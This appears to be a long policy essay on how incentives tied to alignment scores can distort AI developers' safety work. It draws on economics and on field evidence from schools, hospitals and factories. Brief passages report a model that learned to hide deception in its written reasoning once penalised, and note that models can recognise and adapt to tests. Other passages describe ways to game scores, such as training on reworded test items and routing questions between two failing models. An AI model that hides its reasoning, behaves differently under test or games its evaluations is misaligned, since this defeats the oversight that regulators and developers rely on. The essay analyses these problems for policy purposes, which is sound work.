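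A measure of safety is more likely to stay informative once rules depend on it if the easiest way to improve the score is to make the system safer. An inspector who checks whether a company can copy a model's weights to an outside computer is testing the protection directly, and the company can't easily pass without having it. A model's polite refusals are weaker evidence because there are many ways to produce them, not all of which make the model safer. Road tests of cars are better than laboratory tests for the same reason, and the EU began to require them for new car models' pollutant emissions in 2017.

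Looking inside an AI system does not guarantee a structural measure. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model's written reasoning was informative before developers began penalising the model for signs of deception in it. Under the penalty, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and kept the bad behaviour.

A regulator could test for this kind of failure before relying heavily on a measure. It could attach small consequences to a score, raise them in stages, and at each stage compare the scores of a few randomly chosen developers with the findings of a more expensive investigation. If the scores and findings disagreed more as the stakes rose, the regulator could estimate how fast the score loses its value. This is the relationship that Lucas said mattered, though the estimate would cover only the range of stakes the regulator had tried.

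## How outside incentives can weaken a developer's own motive for safety

The multitask model assumes that a rule leaves the developer's own motive for safety work unchanged. But outside rewards or penalties may weaken that motive, an effect known as crowding out. Unmeasured safety work would then decline most, because no outside incentive replaces the lost motive.

In the earlier example, the developer's two kinds of safety work competed, and a reward of 0.75 gave the safest result. Suppose the rule also cuts the developer's own motive from 3 to 2 per unit of work.

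| Situation | Own motive | Reward | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule, motive unchanged | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Rule, motive weakened | 2 | 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Rule repealed, motive still weak | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.8 |

Safety falls by about half, but the developer's score rises because it does more measured work than it did without a rule. A much smaller loss of motive would make the rule pointless. If the motive fell by only 6%, to about 2.83, safety would be back at 4, its level without the rule. Repealing the rule makes things slightly worse if the motive doesn't recover.

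This assumes the rule weakens the motive for both kinds of work. If it weakens only the motive for measured work, the developer shifts effort to unmeasured work and safety falls only to 3.6.

### Why a reward or penalty might weaken the motive

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models a principal who knows something that the agent doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is. If she offers large rewards mainly for unpleasant tasks, the agent will take a large reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant. The reward then raises effort less than it otherwise would, and after it stops, the agent still believes the task is unpleasant.

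Crowding out of this kind happens only if the principal knows something the agent doesn't and is more willing to offer rewards when that information is bad. A regulator usually knows less about AI than the developer does. Where it knows more, perhaps from classified intelligence or from incidents that rivals reported in confidence, a strict rule might convince the developer that the danger is greater than it had thought, which could strengthen its motive for safety.

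Distrust seems a more likely problem. Bénabou and Tirole cite a model by Florian Herold in which strong incentives reveal that the principal doesn't trust the agent, and this harms other parts of their relationship. A developer that thinks officials expect it to cheat may stop telling them about problems that no rule requires it to report.

A penalty can also lead managers to treat neglecting a duty as something they can pay for. They may stop asking whether an early release is responsible and start asking whether it would earn more than the fine. An early release would often earn more than $1 million, the maximum fine under California's law.

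Finally, a reward can hide who acts from conviction. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), assume that an agent who does an amount a of some good work receives

(v_a + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

Here y is the reward per unit, C is the cost, v_a is how much the agent cares about the cause, and v_y is how much it cares about money. The last two terms represent the agent's reputation. Observers estimate v_a and v_y from what the agent does and what it is paid. The agent wants to look caring (with weight μ_a) and not greedy (with weight μ_y).

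A simpler example shows how a reward weakens reputation. Suppose half of all developers are committed to safety. A voluntary research programme costs 5, and a committed developer values the work itself at 3, while the others value it at nothing. A reputation for commitment is worth 4 if observers are certain of it and proportionately less if they aren't. With no reward, only committed developers run the programme, so observers can be certain that any developer running it is committed. Each committed developer therefore gains 3 + 4 − 5 = 2.

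Now suppose a regulator pays 2 to any developer with such a programme. A third of the uncommitted developers join. Observers are then only 75% sure that a participant is committed, so joining is no longer profitable for the rest. A committed developer now gains 3 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 3. The payment of 2 leaves it only 1 better off, because its reputation is worth less.

In this case the reward still increases the total amount of good work. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people also differ in how much they care about money, the total can fall, and may drop sharply as soon as any reward is offered.

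AI companies may be quite sensitive to this effect, since some of them use a reputation for caution to attract researchers and customers. If every company has to pass the same alignment test, passing it no longer distinguishes a cautious company. A company could still stand out through work that no rule rewards, such as publishing research on unfamiliar failures. But this works only if outsiders can see the work, and they can't see most of a company's security culture.

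### Late parents and controlled workers

The best-known field evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups there for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for pickups more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after week 16.

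| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt they were taking advantage of a teacher's kindness when they were late, and the fine let them buy her time instead. The fine was also cheap. It was close to the market rate for babysitting, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents were rarely more than half an hour late.

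Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, which involves no change in moral feeling. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after it was removed. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. In AI regulation, what developers learn from a fine might matter as much as any moral effect, because a modest statutory fine could reassure a developer that had feared something worse.

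Later results are mixed. Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town, started fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the success to the town consulting parents first, explaining how lateness affected staff, and making the fine rise with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with expulsion as a last resort. Because all the centres adopted the fine, the only comparison is between one year and the next. Its fine is still the more encouraging precedent for a regulator, which can also consult companies and scale its fines to their revenue.

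Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and showed no sign of the shift in moral concern that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because people may not predict their own lateness well.

Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) tested distrust more directly. Each agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received twice the amount given. The principal could first impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free to give any amount. Agents said what they would give in each case.

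| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if free | Average gift if controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A low minimum did the most damage, because it prevented little selfishness but still offended generous agents. Agents gave more when the minimum was part of the experiment's rules than when the principal chose it. A law that applies to every large developer may therefore cause less resentment than a demand aimed at one developer.

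Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. They mostly found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control.

Laboratory studies as a whole support crowding out under some conditions. In 1999 the psychologists Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that people who had expected a tangible reward for an interesting task spent less of their free time on it afterwards, while praise had the opposite effect. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) reviewed studies of performance covering more than 200,000 people. They found that people's own motivation still predicted performance when there were incentives, and that it predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. If this holds for safety staff, an incentive could produce plenty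 of test results without the curiosity needed to find new failures.

These findings also complicate the multitask model's case for weak incentives. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, people who were paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were offered nothing per answer, but larger payments did not have this effect. A small reward might weaken a developer's own motive for safety without adding much incentive to replace it, while a large reward would draw more effort away from work that isn't measured.

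### Whether companies react as people do

Some of the founders, managers and researchers who make a company's decisions care about safety, even if its shareholders have only ever cared about profit. Outside incentives could crowd out these people's motivation, most plausibly in small research teams with a lot of freedom. The reputational effect doesn't depend on anyone caring about safety, because a company can lose the commercial benefit of looking responsible.

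Studies of environmental regulation suggest that the form of pressure matters. Short and Toffel (2010) examined American industrial plants that had promised to find and correct their own violations of the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it. Close inspection and a company's own commitment thus seemed to work together, while direct threats may have produced insincere promises.

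In a survey of 233 American firms, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) found that most already complied with the law. News of penalties against other companies mostly reminded managers to check their procedures and reassured them that they weren't foolish to obey the law while others cheated, rather than frightening them into compliance. That is closer to strengthening a motive than to crowding it out, although managers answering a survey have reason to present themselves as law-abiding.

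Neither study concerns alignment scores, and polluting plants have much clearer duties than AI developers do. The studies make it hard to believe that penalties generally destroy a company's willingness to do more than it must, but a badly designed score might still do so.

### Staff departures in 2026

Several people left leading AI developers in 2026 with public warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Associated Press, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). He had worked on training models, so he was not safety staff in the usual sense (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). He left two months before his stock options would have vested, which suggests that money did not easily outweigh his motive for leaving (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon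 Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He wrote that his colleagues tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models' abilities did not exceed its capacity to manage them.

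The two men's departures suggest that some staff have strong motives of their own, and that commercial pressure can frustrate those motives even without regulation. They are not evidence that rules weaken people's own commitment to safety, because neither man blamed a regulator's tests and American law attached almost no penalties to alignment scores at the time. Robinson's case also suggests that a company can keep producing safety reports while the person in charge of them loses confidence in the work behind them.

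Resignations would be a poor measure of the motivation of those who remain. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet, but did not resign with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Some departures are also involuntary. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

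### Who stays when safety work becomes test preparation

A company's motive can weaken even if no individual's does, because different people may want to work there. Suppose three members of a six-person safety team value a unit of safety work at 5 and the other three value it at 1, so the average is 3. If two of the most committed members leave because the job has become mostly preparing for tests, the average falls to 2, the same drop that halved safety in the worked example.

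Researchers seem to care about this kind of freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them pursue and publish their own research offered lower wages. By the same logic, a developer that turned its safety researchers into test specialists would have to pay them more or lose those who valued the research most.

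Selection could also work the other way. A test that can block a release gives safety staff some power over managers who are in a hurry, so people who would otherwise have quit in frustration might stay. Robinson seems to be someone whom stricter rules could have kept. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports Robinson's call for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Exit interviews and records of moves between teams would help show which effect is larger, but companies have little reason to publish them.

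### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules can accept this account of motivation and still argue that voluntary safety will not last, because companies that spend time on it are at a competitive disadvantage. If so, comparing a rule with the developer's present motive is misleading, since competition will weaken that motive. In the worked example, suppose competition alone would cut the motive from 3 to 2. Without a rule, safety falls to 1.8. With the motive still at 2, a reward of 0.75 raises safety to 1.9. If the rule also keeps the motive at 3 by holding competitors to the same standard, safety reaches 4.5.

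The chemical industry offers some support. Its American trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, at first without penalties for members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other firms, and probably more slowly. The lack of penalties may even have attracted companies that wanted to deflect criticism.

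AI developers still sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model around the time Robinson left, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. No American law required this, but the company was under intense public scrutiny that week. Its restraint might be harder to sustain when attention fades and a rival is about to release something better.

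The concern that competition will weaken developers' own motive for safety seems better supported than the concern that regulation will, at least for the largest companies. That is a reason for binding rules, but not necessarily for penalties based on scores. A compulsory test might delay every developer by a month, but safety staff would gain time for other work only if preparing for the test took less than a month.

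## Evidence from schools, hospitals and factories

Nobody has yet tested the multitask model on AI developers, but economists have tested it on factory workers, teachers and hospitals. In some of these tests, rewarding measured work damaged other work, while in others it did no detectable harm or even improved the other work. Good tests are hard to design because the researcher has to observe work that the principal can't see. If the principal can see it too, agents have a reason to keep doing it well even without a bonus.

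### Output bonuses and hidden quality

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by using secret inspectors. They studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in southeastern China, who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but checked at most 5% of the goods for defects and didn't record who had made them. The inspectors checked everything, out of the workers' sight, and traced each defect to a worker.

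After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a bonus for output above an hourly target. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. The other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped.

Workers produced about 16% more with the bonus than with the letter alone. Their average defect rate was 1.6% with the bonus, 1.2% with the letter and 0.9% in the baseline period. The difference in defect rates between the bonus and the letter narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was clearly significant when the researchers compared each worker with their own earlier results.

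Only workers on a fixed hourly wage traded quality for output. The bonus raised their output by 29%, and their defects rose significantly. Workers whose normal pay already depended on output produced only 4% more, with no significant change in defects. This second result gives limited reassurance, because these workers may have sacrificed some quality for speed long before the experiment began. That would explain why a further reward for speed changed little.

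Whether managers could see quality also mattered. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List found that an output bonus did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees got faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. However, their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter. A regulator might therefore protect some unscored safety work just by observing it.

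### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

In two randomised trials, one in Kenya and one in India, teacher bonuses raised the rewarded result by about 0.22 standard deviations after two years, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The effects on unrewarded outcomes differed considerably between the two trials.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 rural primary schools in Kenya. At 50 of them, chosen at random, a charity offered teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if their pupils did well in the district exams. So that schools wouldn't discourage weak pupils from taking the exams, the charity gave anyone who missed one a very low score, which was 15 out of 100 in most subjects. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so schools could improve their result just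 by getting more pupils to turn up.

About two-thirds of the improvement came from this. Among pupils who took the exams, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. Scores showed no clear gain on a separate exam that had no prizes and mostly different kinds of questions. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at other schools.

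The Kenyan trial's estimates for the year after the prizes ended are too imprecise to show whether the gains lasted. They are consistent with pupils keeping all of what they had gained or none of it, though people sometimes cite the trial as proof that such gains don't last. The trial also found no decline in any unrewarded work, so it is better evidence that a reward can improve little besides the measure than that it damages other work.

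The Indian trial found broader benefits. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) followed 300 government schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, teachers could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's progress, and the rest had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary.

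| Subject | Bonus attached? | Gain after two years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |

Pupils also improved on questions that tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way, which are hard to drill for. The gains in science and social studies seem to have come from pupils' progress in maths and especially language. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for progress in those two subjects, the bonus had almost no further effect on the others. In the multitask model's terms, the rewarded and unrewarded subjects were complements. Teachers in India came to school no more often than before, but they taught more when they were there.

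A national study had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day, much as in Kenya, so a low starting level of effort can't explain why India did better. The design of the rewards seems more important. The Indian bonus rose steadily with the average improvement of all pupils, so teachers couldn't earn it by attending only to those near a pass mark. Pupils who skipped the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having gone backwards. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally. But the trials also differed in the size and form of the rewards and perhaps in the training of teachers, and Glewwe and colleagues did not think the evidence could separate these explanations.

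Later research suggests that both trials had unusually large effects. *Teacher Merit Pay* (Pham, Nguyen and Springer, 2021) combined 37 studies and found an average gain of only about 0.04 standard deviations in test scores. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports an experiment at private schools in Pakistan in which some teachers' raises depended on test scores and others' on a manager's judgment. Both kinds of raise improved test scores by similar amounts, but pupils of the teachers judged on scores did worse on other outcomes, such as social and emotional development. This is closer to what the multitask model predicts when tasks compete.

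### When cheating is easier than teaching

Chicago's public schools raised the stakes of their tests in 1996. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school on probation could eventually lose its staff. Pupils in some grades also had to pass the tests to move up a year.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined answers from pupils in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable patterns, such as half a weak class giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true rate is probably higher, because when they changed six answers for half a class themselves, their method detected the change less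 than 60% of the time.

In 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives reading gains since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The city average was 14.3.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |

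On the original test, the likely cheaters' students scored well above the good teachers' students. On the retest, the likely cheaters' students fell slightly below the city average, while the good teachers' students kept their gains.

After 1996 cheating rose sharply in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of results looked like cheating over the whole period. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added about 0.4 percentage points to the probability that its results looked like cheating, and the rule on moving up a year added about 0.65. The threat of replacing staff was enough by itself, since the city didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years.

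Teachers were also more likely to cheat when they had more opportunity. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. Jacob and Levitt thought that proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. The Indian trial, which used outside teams, found only two cases.

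Safeguards do less to prevent legal forms of gaming. Jacob and Levitt cite other research finding that Chicago schools moved effort away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. Glewwe and colleagues mention school districts in Virginia that served higher-calorie lunches on test days.

### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait of 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment, then cut it in stages to six months by December 2005. Managers of hospitals that missed the target could lose their jobs, while successful managers gained more freedom. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this government by "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They argued that it rested on the assumptions that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole and that gaming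 didn't matter.

Eye services in Bristol met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients were thought to have lost their vision over two years, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ.

On average, though, the targets seem to have worked. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. They found that the English targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more non-emergency patients without treating fewer emergencies, and some measures of quality improved. Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists by removing some patients, temporarily or permanently,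 but Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients' health.

Wales is another comparison, because it had similar policies and resources to England until 2001. After that, the two differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) concluded in *Naming & Shaming* that England's harsher consequences shortened waits. Bevan and Hood had criticised the English regime, but Bevan later defended it. He argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the earlier system had rewarded failure and penalised success, and that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

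According to the Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?*, large increases in funding also made rapid improvement easier, while the pressure to meet targets led to bullying, manipulated data and services designed around what was measured.

A separate target required emergency departments to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimated that this cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The target also distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive wards. Despite these distortions, deaths fell by 14%, probably because patients waited less.

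The losses in Bristol are consistent with these averages. National data on hospital admissions might not show eye damage caused by a delayed outpatient appointment, and 25 cases would have little effect on a national average. Studies that find no harm to unmeasured work have usually examined only the part of that work that was recorded.

### Conditions that predict distortion

| Case | Breadth of the measure | Ease of manipulation | Starting level of effort | Effect of measured work on other work | Result for other work |
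|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories, fixed wage | Output only | Easy, because managers rarely checked quality | Room to work faster | Competed with it | More defects |
| Kenyan schools | Exam scores and turnout | Easy, because turnout alone raised the result | Low | Little sign of help | No clear change |
| Chicago schools | Mainly reading and maths | Easy where teachers tested their own pupils | Not known | Probably competed with it | Less attention to untested subjects |
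| Indian schools | Progress of all pupils in two subjects | Hard, because outsiders ran the tests | Low | Helped it | Improved |
| English hospital waits | Waiting time only | Possible, by removing patients from lists | Room to improve, with extra money | Mixed | No average harm found, but serious harm in Bristol |

No single condition explains all the results. English waiting-time targets were as narrow as the factory bonus, but a shorter wait is itself part of good care and can save lives. An exam score is valuable mainly as a sign of learning. A narrow measure seems safer when it records something people want for its own sake.

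Broader measures can still help. *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Rwanda of a bonus that depended on teachers' attendance, preparation and classroom practice as well as on pupils' results. By the second year, the bonus had raised learning by 0.16 standard deviations through extra effort alone. Because it counted attendance, it dealt directly with teacher absence, a problem the Kenyan and Indian bonuses left untouched.

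A reward is more likely to be worthwhile when effort starts low, because the gain from working harder can exceed the loss from working on the wrong things. Low initial effort doesn't prevent distortion, though, and the factory workers with the most room to speed up were the ones whose quality suffered. How easily the measure can be manipulated and how the tasks are related seem to be better guides than initial effort to what will happen to unmeasured work, although a handful of studies can't establish a general ranking.

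### How alignment tests compare

Most alignment tests are narrow, and few measure something people value for its own sake, the way they value a shorter hospital wait. The broader parts of the European Code of Practice depend on judgment rather than a score.

Developers could also easily manipulate many alignment scores. Under China's standard they write the questions, run the test and mark the answers, which gives them more control than the Chicago teachers had. Outside testers would help, as they did in India. But some AI models can recognise tests and adapt to them, whereas a child usually can't tell a research test from an ordinary one and hide bad habits during it.

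Developers probably differ a lot in how much safety work they already do. One that does hardly any safety testing resembles a school where teachers are often absent, and even a crude test might make its systems safer. At a leading developer whose few specialists are already busy, the same test is more likely to displace other work. A single rule could improve safety at the weakest companies and reduce it at the most careful ones.

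It is also unknown whether measured safety work helps unmeasured safety work. A regulator could investigate this by assessing developers on a few risks that don't count towards the official score, as the researchers in the Indian trial did with science and social studies. If those results improved along with the score, that would be evidence that the two kinds of work help each other.

On present evidence, alignment tests look more like the exams in Chicago and Kenya than those in Andhra Pradesh. That is a reason to fix the tests, especially by taking control of them away from developers, before attaching large rewards or penalties to them.

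### Rare catastrophic failures

Most of these studies involve no failure that is both very rare and very harmful. In the Chinese factories, 100 items made without the bonus contained about 1.2 defects, assuming at most one per item. The bonus added about 16 items and 0.7 defects. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it did more good than harm unless one defect cost as much as about 25 items were worth, which is unlikely for a clock. But if an AI developer neglects the security of a dangerous model's weights, a single failure could outweigh any improvement in the developer's scores.

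Researchers would also struggle to detect such an effect. Schools teach thousands of pupils and hospitals treat millions of patients, so even modest changes show up within a few years. Suppose a scoring rule doubled each AI developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Among ten developers over five years, the chance of no catastrophe would fall only from about 95% to 90%. The regulator would most likely see rising scores and no catastrophes, just as it would if the rule had worked.

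## Balancing incentives across several alignment measures

If rewarding one score draws effort away from everything it leaves out, an obvious remedy is to add more scores. According to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, firms that reward only part of a job often do this, which makes their pay plans more complex. Extra measures keep effort balanced only if the rewards attached to them are in the right proportion, and a developer usually knows more than its regulator about what that proportion is.

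### The equal-compensation principle

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts give the rule for choosing that proportion in their 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*. When an agent can shift effort freely between tasks and the principal cannot observe the split, an extra hour must earn the agent the same reward on every task the principal wants done.

The proof is short. Suppose a developer spends t₁, t₂ and t₃ hours on three tasks that pay p₁, p₂ and p₃ an hour, and its cost C depends only on the total. It maximises

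p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + p₃t₃ − C(t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Moving an hour from the second task to the first doesn't change the total hours, so the developer's cost stays the same and it gains p₁ − p₂. If p₁ is larger than p₂, the developer keeps moving hours until the second task has none. It will therefore work on all three tasks only if p₁, p₂ and p₃ are equal.

A regulator rewards a developer for points on a test rather than for hours of work. If an hour of work adds k points and each point has weight w in the reward, the developer's reward for that hour is wk. A score that is harder to raise therefore needs a higher weight per point to give the same reward per hour. The table gives an example with three alignment measures.

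| Measure | Points gained per researcher-month | Monthly pay if every weight is 1 | Balancing weight | Monthly pay with balancing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Honesty over long tasks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With equal weights, the developer works only on refusals. Weights of 1, 2 and 5 make it barely willing to work on all three measures. If a month of work on honesty actually adds 1.9 points, the weighted reward is 9.5 and the developer does no work on honesty.

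The balance is less fragile if each month of work on a score adds less than the one before. Suppose each score rises with the square root of the time spent on it. With equal weights, the developer then spends about 3% of its time on honesty, and with the balancing weights it spends a third. Overestimating the gain on honesty by the same 5% lowers that share only to 31%. A regulator who wanted honesty to get twice as much time as each of the other two would raise its weight from 5 to about 7.1.

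A high weight also increases the effect of chance errors and the reward for gaming. A two-point error changes the developer's reward by 10 on the honesty score, but only by 2 on the refusal score. If training on reworded test questions raises the honesty score by four points a month, it adds 20 a month to the reward, twice as much as any genuine safety work. The score that is hardest to raise by genuine work has the highest weight, so it needs the most protection against gaming.

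### When an essential task has no measure

A fourth task is to look for failures that nobody has listed. No score reflects this work, so the developer gets no reward for it whatever weights the regulator chooses. If the developer can shift effort freely between tasks, it will work on the fourth only if the other three also earn no reward, just as the home contractor should get no bonus for punctuality.

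A regulator with three good tests may still have reason not to reward developers for their results if other parts of alignment can't be measured. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom say that the case for rewarding any activity gets weaker as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. When developers can't shift effort as freely between tasks, the rewards can be above zero, but they should still be lower than if every task had a measure.

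Health economists have made a similar recommendation. *The effect of internal salary incentives based on insurance payment*, which reports an experiment on doctors' decisions, cites a proposal to pay providers a large base amount and only a small reward for measured results. In the experiment, patients benefited most when doctors received fixed wages.

### Sums, pass marks and joint success

The balancing weights depend on how hard each score is to raise, which may differ between developers. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, consider two types of agent, each of which finds a different task easier. Only the agent knows its type.

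Suppose one developer finds the second of two tasks 1.5 times as costly as the first, and another developer finds the reverse. To keep the first developer working on both tasks, the regulator has to pay 1.5 times as much for the second task as for the first. The other developer will work on both only if the regulator pays 1.5 times as much for the first task. No fixed pair of weights can satisfy both conditions, so at least one developer will specialise, and with equal weights both will. Ederer and colleagues propose leaving agents unsure which task will earn more.

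MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, propose a different solution to the same problem. Their agent would rather concentrate on one task, but the principal needs both. Each task either succeeds or fails, so a contract sets at most four payments, one for each combination of outcomes. They find that only success on both tasks should earn a large reward. As Ederer and colleagues explain, the more the principal needs the two tasks together, the more the reward should be concentrated on success in both.

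For example, a developer has ten safety researchers. Each can add 10 points to the developer's score in the area the developer finds easy, or 5 points in the area it finds hard. A score of 50 means the model has a 50% chance of behaving well in a surprise trial in that area. The developer gives other work to any researchers it doesn't need.

| Rule | Researchers in the easy area | Researchers in the hard area | Scores |
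|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the sum of the scores | 10 | 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Pass mark of 30 in each area | 3 | 6 | 30 and 30 |
| Pass mark of 40 in each area, with a separate fine for each failure | 4 | 0 | 40 and 0 |
| Reward only if the model behaves well in both trials | 5 | 5 | 50 and 25 |

If the developer puts x researchers in the easy area, its chance of succeeding in both trials is 0.1x × 0.05(10 − x), assuming the trials are independent. This chance is highest when x is 5. A developer with the opposite strengths would also choose an even split, so the regulator doesn't need to know which area each developer finds easy. The reward makes the tasks complements for the developer, because a better chance in one area makes success in the other worth more.

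With pass marks, the regulator doesn't have to choose weights either, but it does need to know how much a developer can achieve. If the pass mark is 30, the developer has a researcher to spare and no reason to do better. If it is 40, the developer would need twelve researchers, so it gives up on the hard area and pays the fine. If a licence required both passes, the developer would have to hire more people or leave the market. A licence that requires every pass, like the separate gates that *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes, is itself a reward for joint success.

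Rewarding only joint success leaves a lot to chance. In the example, the developer succeeds in both trials only one time in eight. Even a developer with a 90% chance of success in each of ten areas would succeed in all of them only about 35% of the time. A developer that was sure it would fail in one area would have no reason to work on the others.

MacDonald and Marx also find that the best payment typically doesn't rise steadily with success. An agent may earn less for one success than for none, because one success and one failure is the result a specialist would produce. A regulator could hardly copy this feature, since a developer can fail a test on purpose.

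### Mixing two models that fail

A requirement to pass every test has another weakness. China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another. Suppose a company has two models that both fail.

| Service | Refuses when it should | Refuses when it should answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 99% | 8% | Fails |
| Permissive model | 92% | 1% | Fails |
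| Each question sent to one of them at random | 95.5% | 4.5% | Passes |

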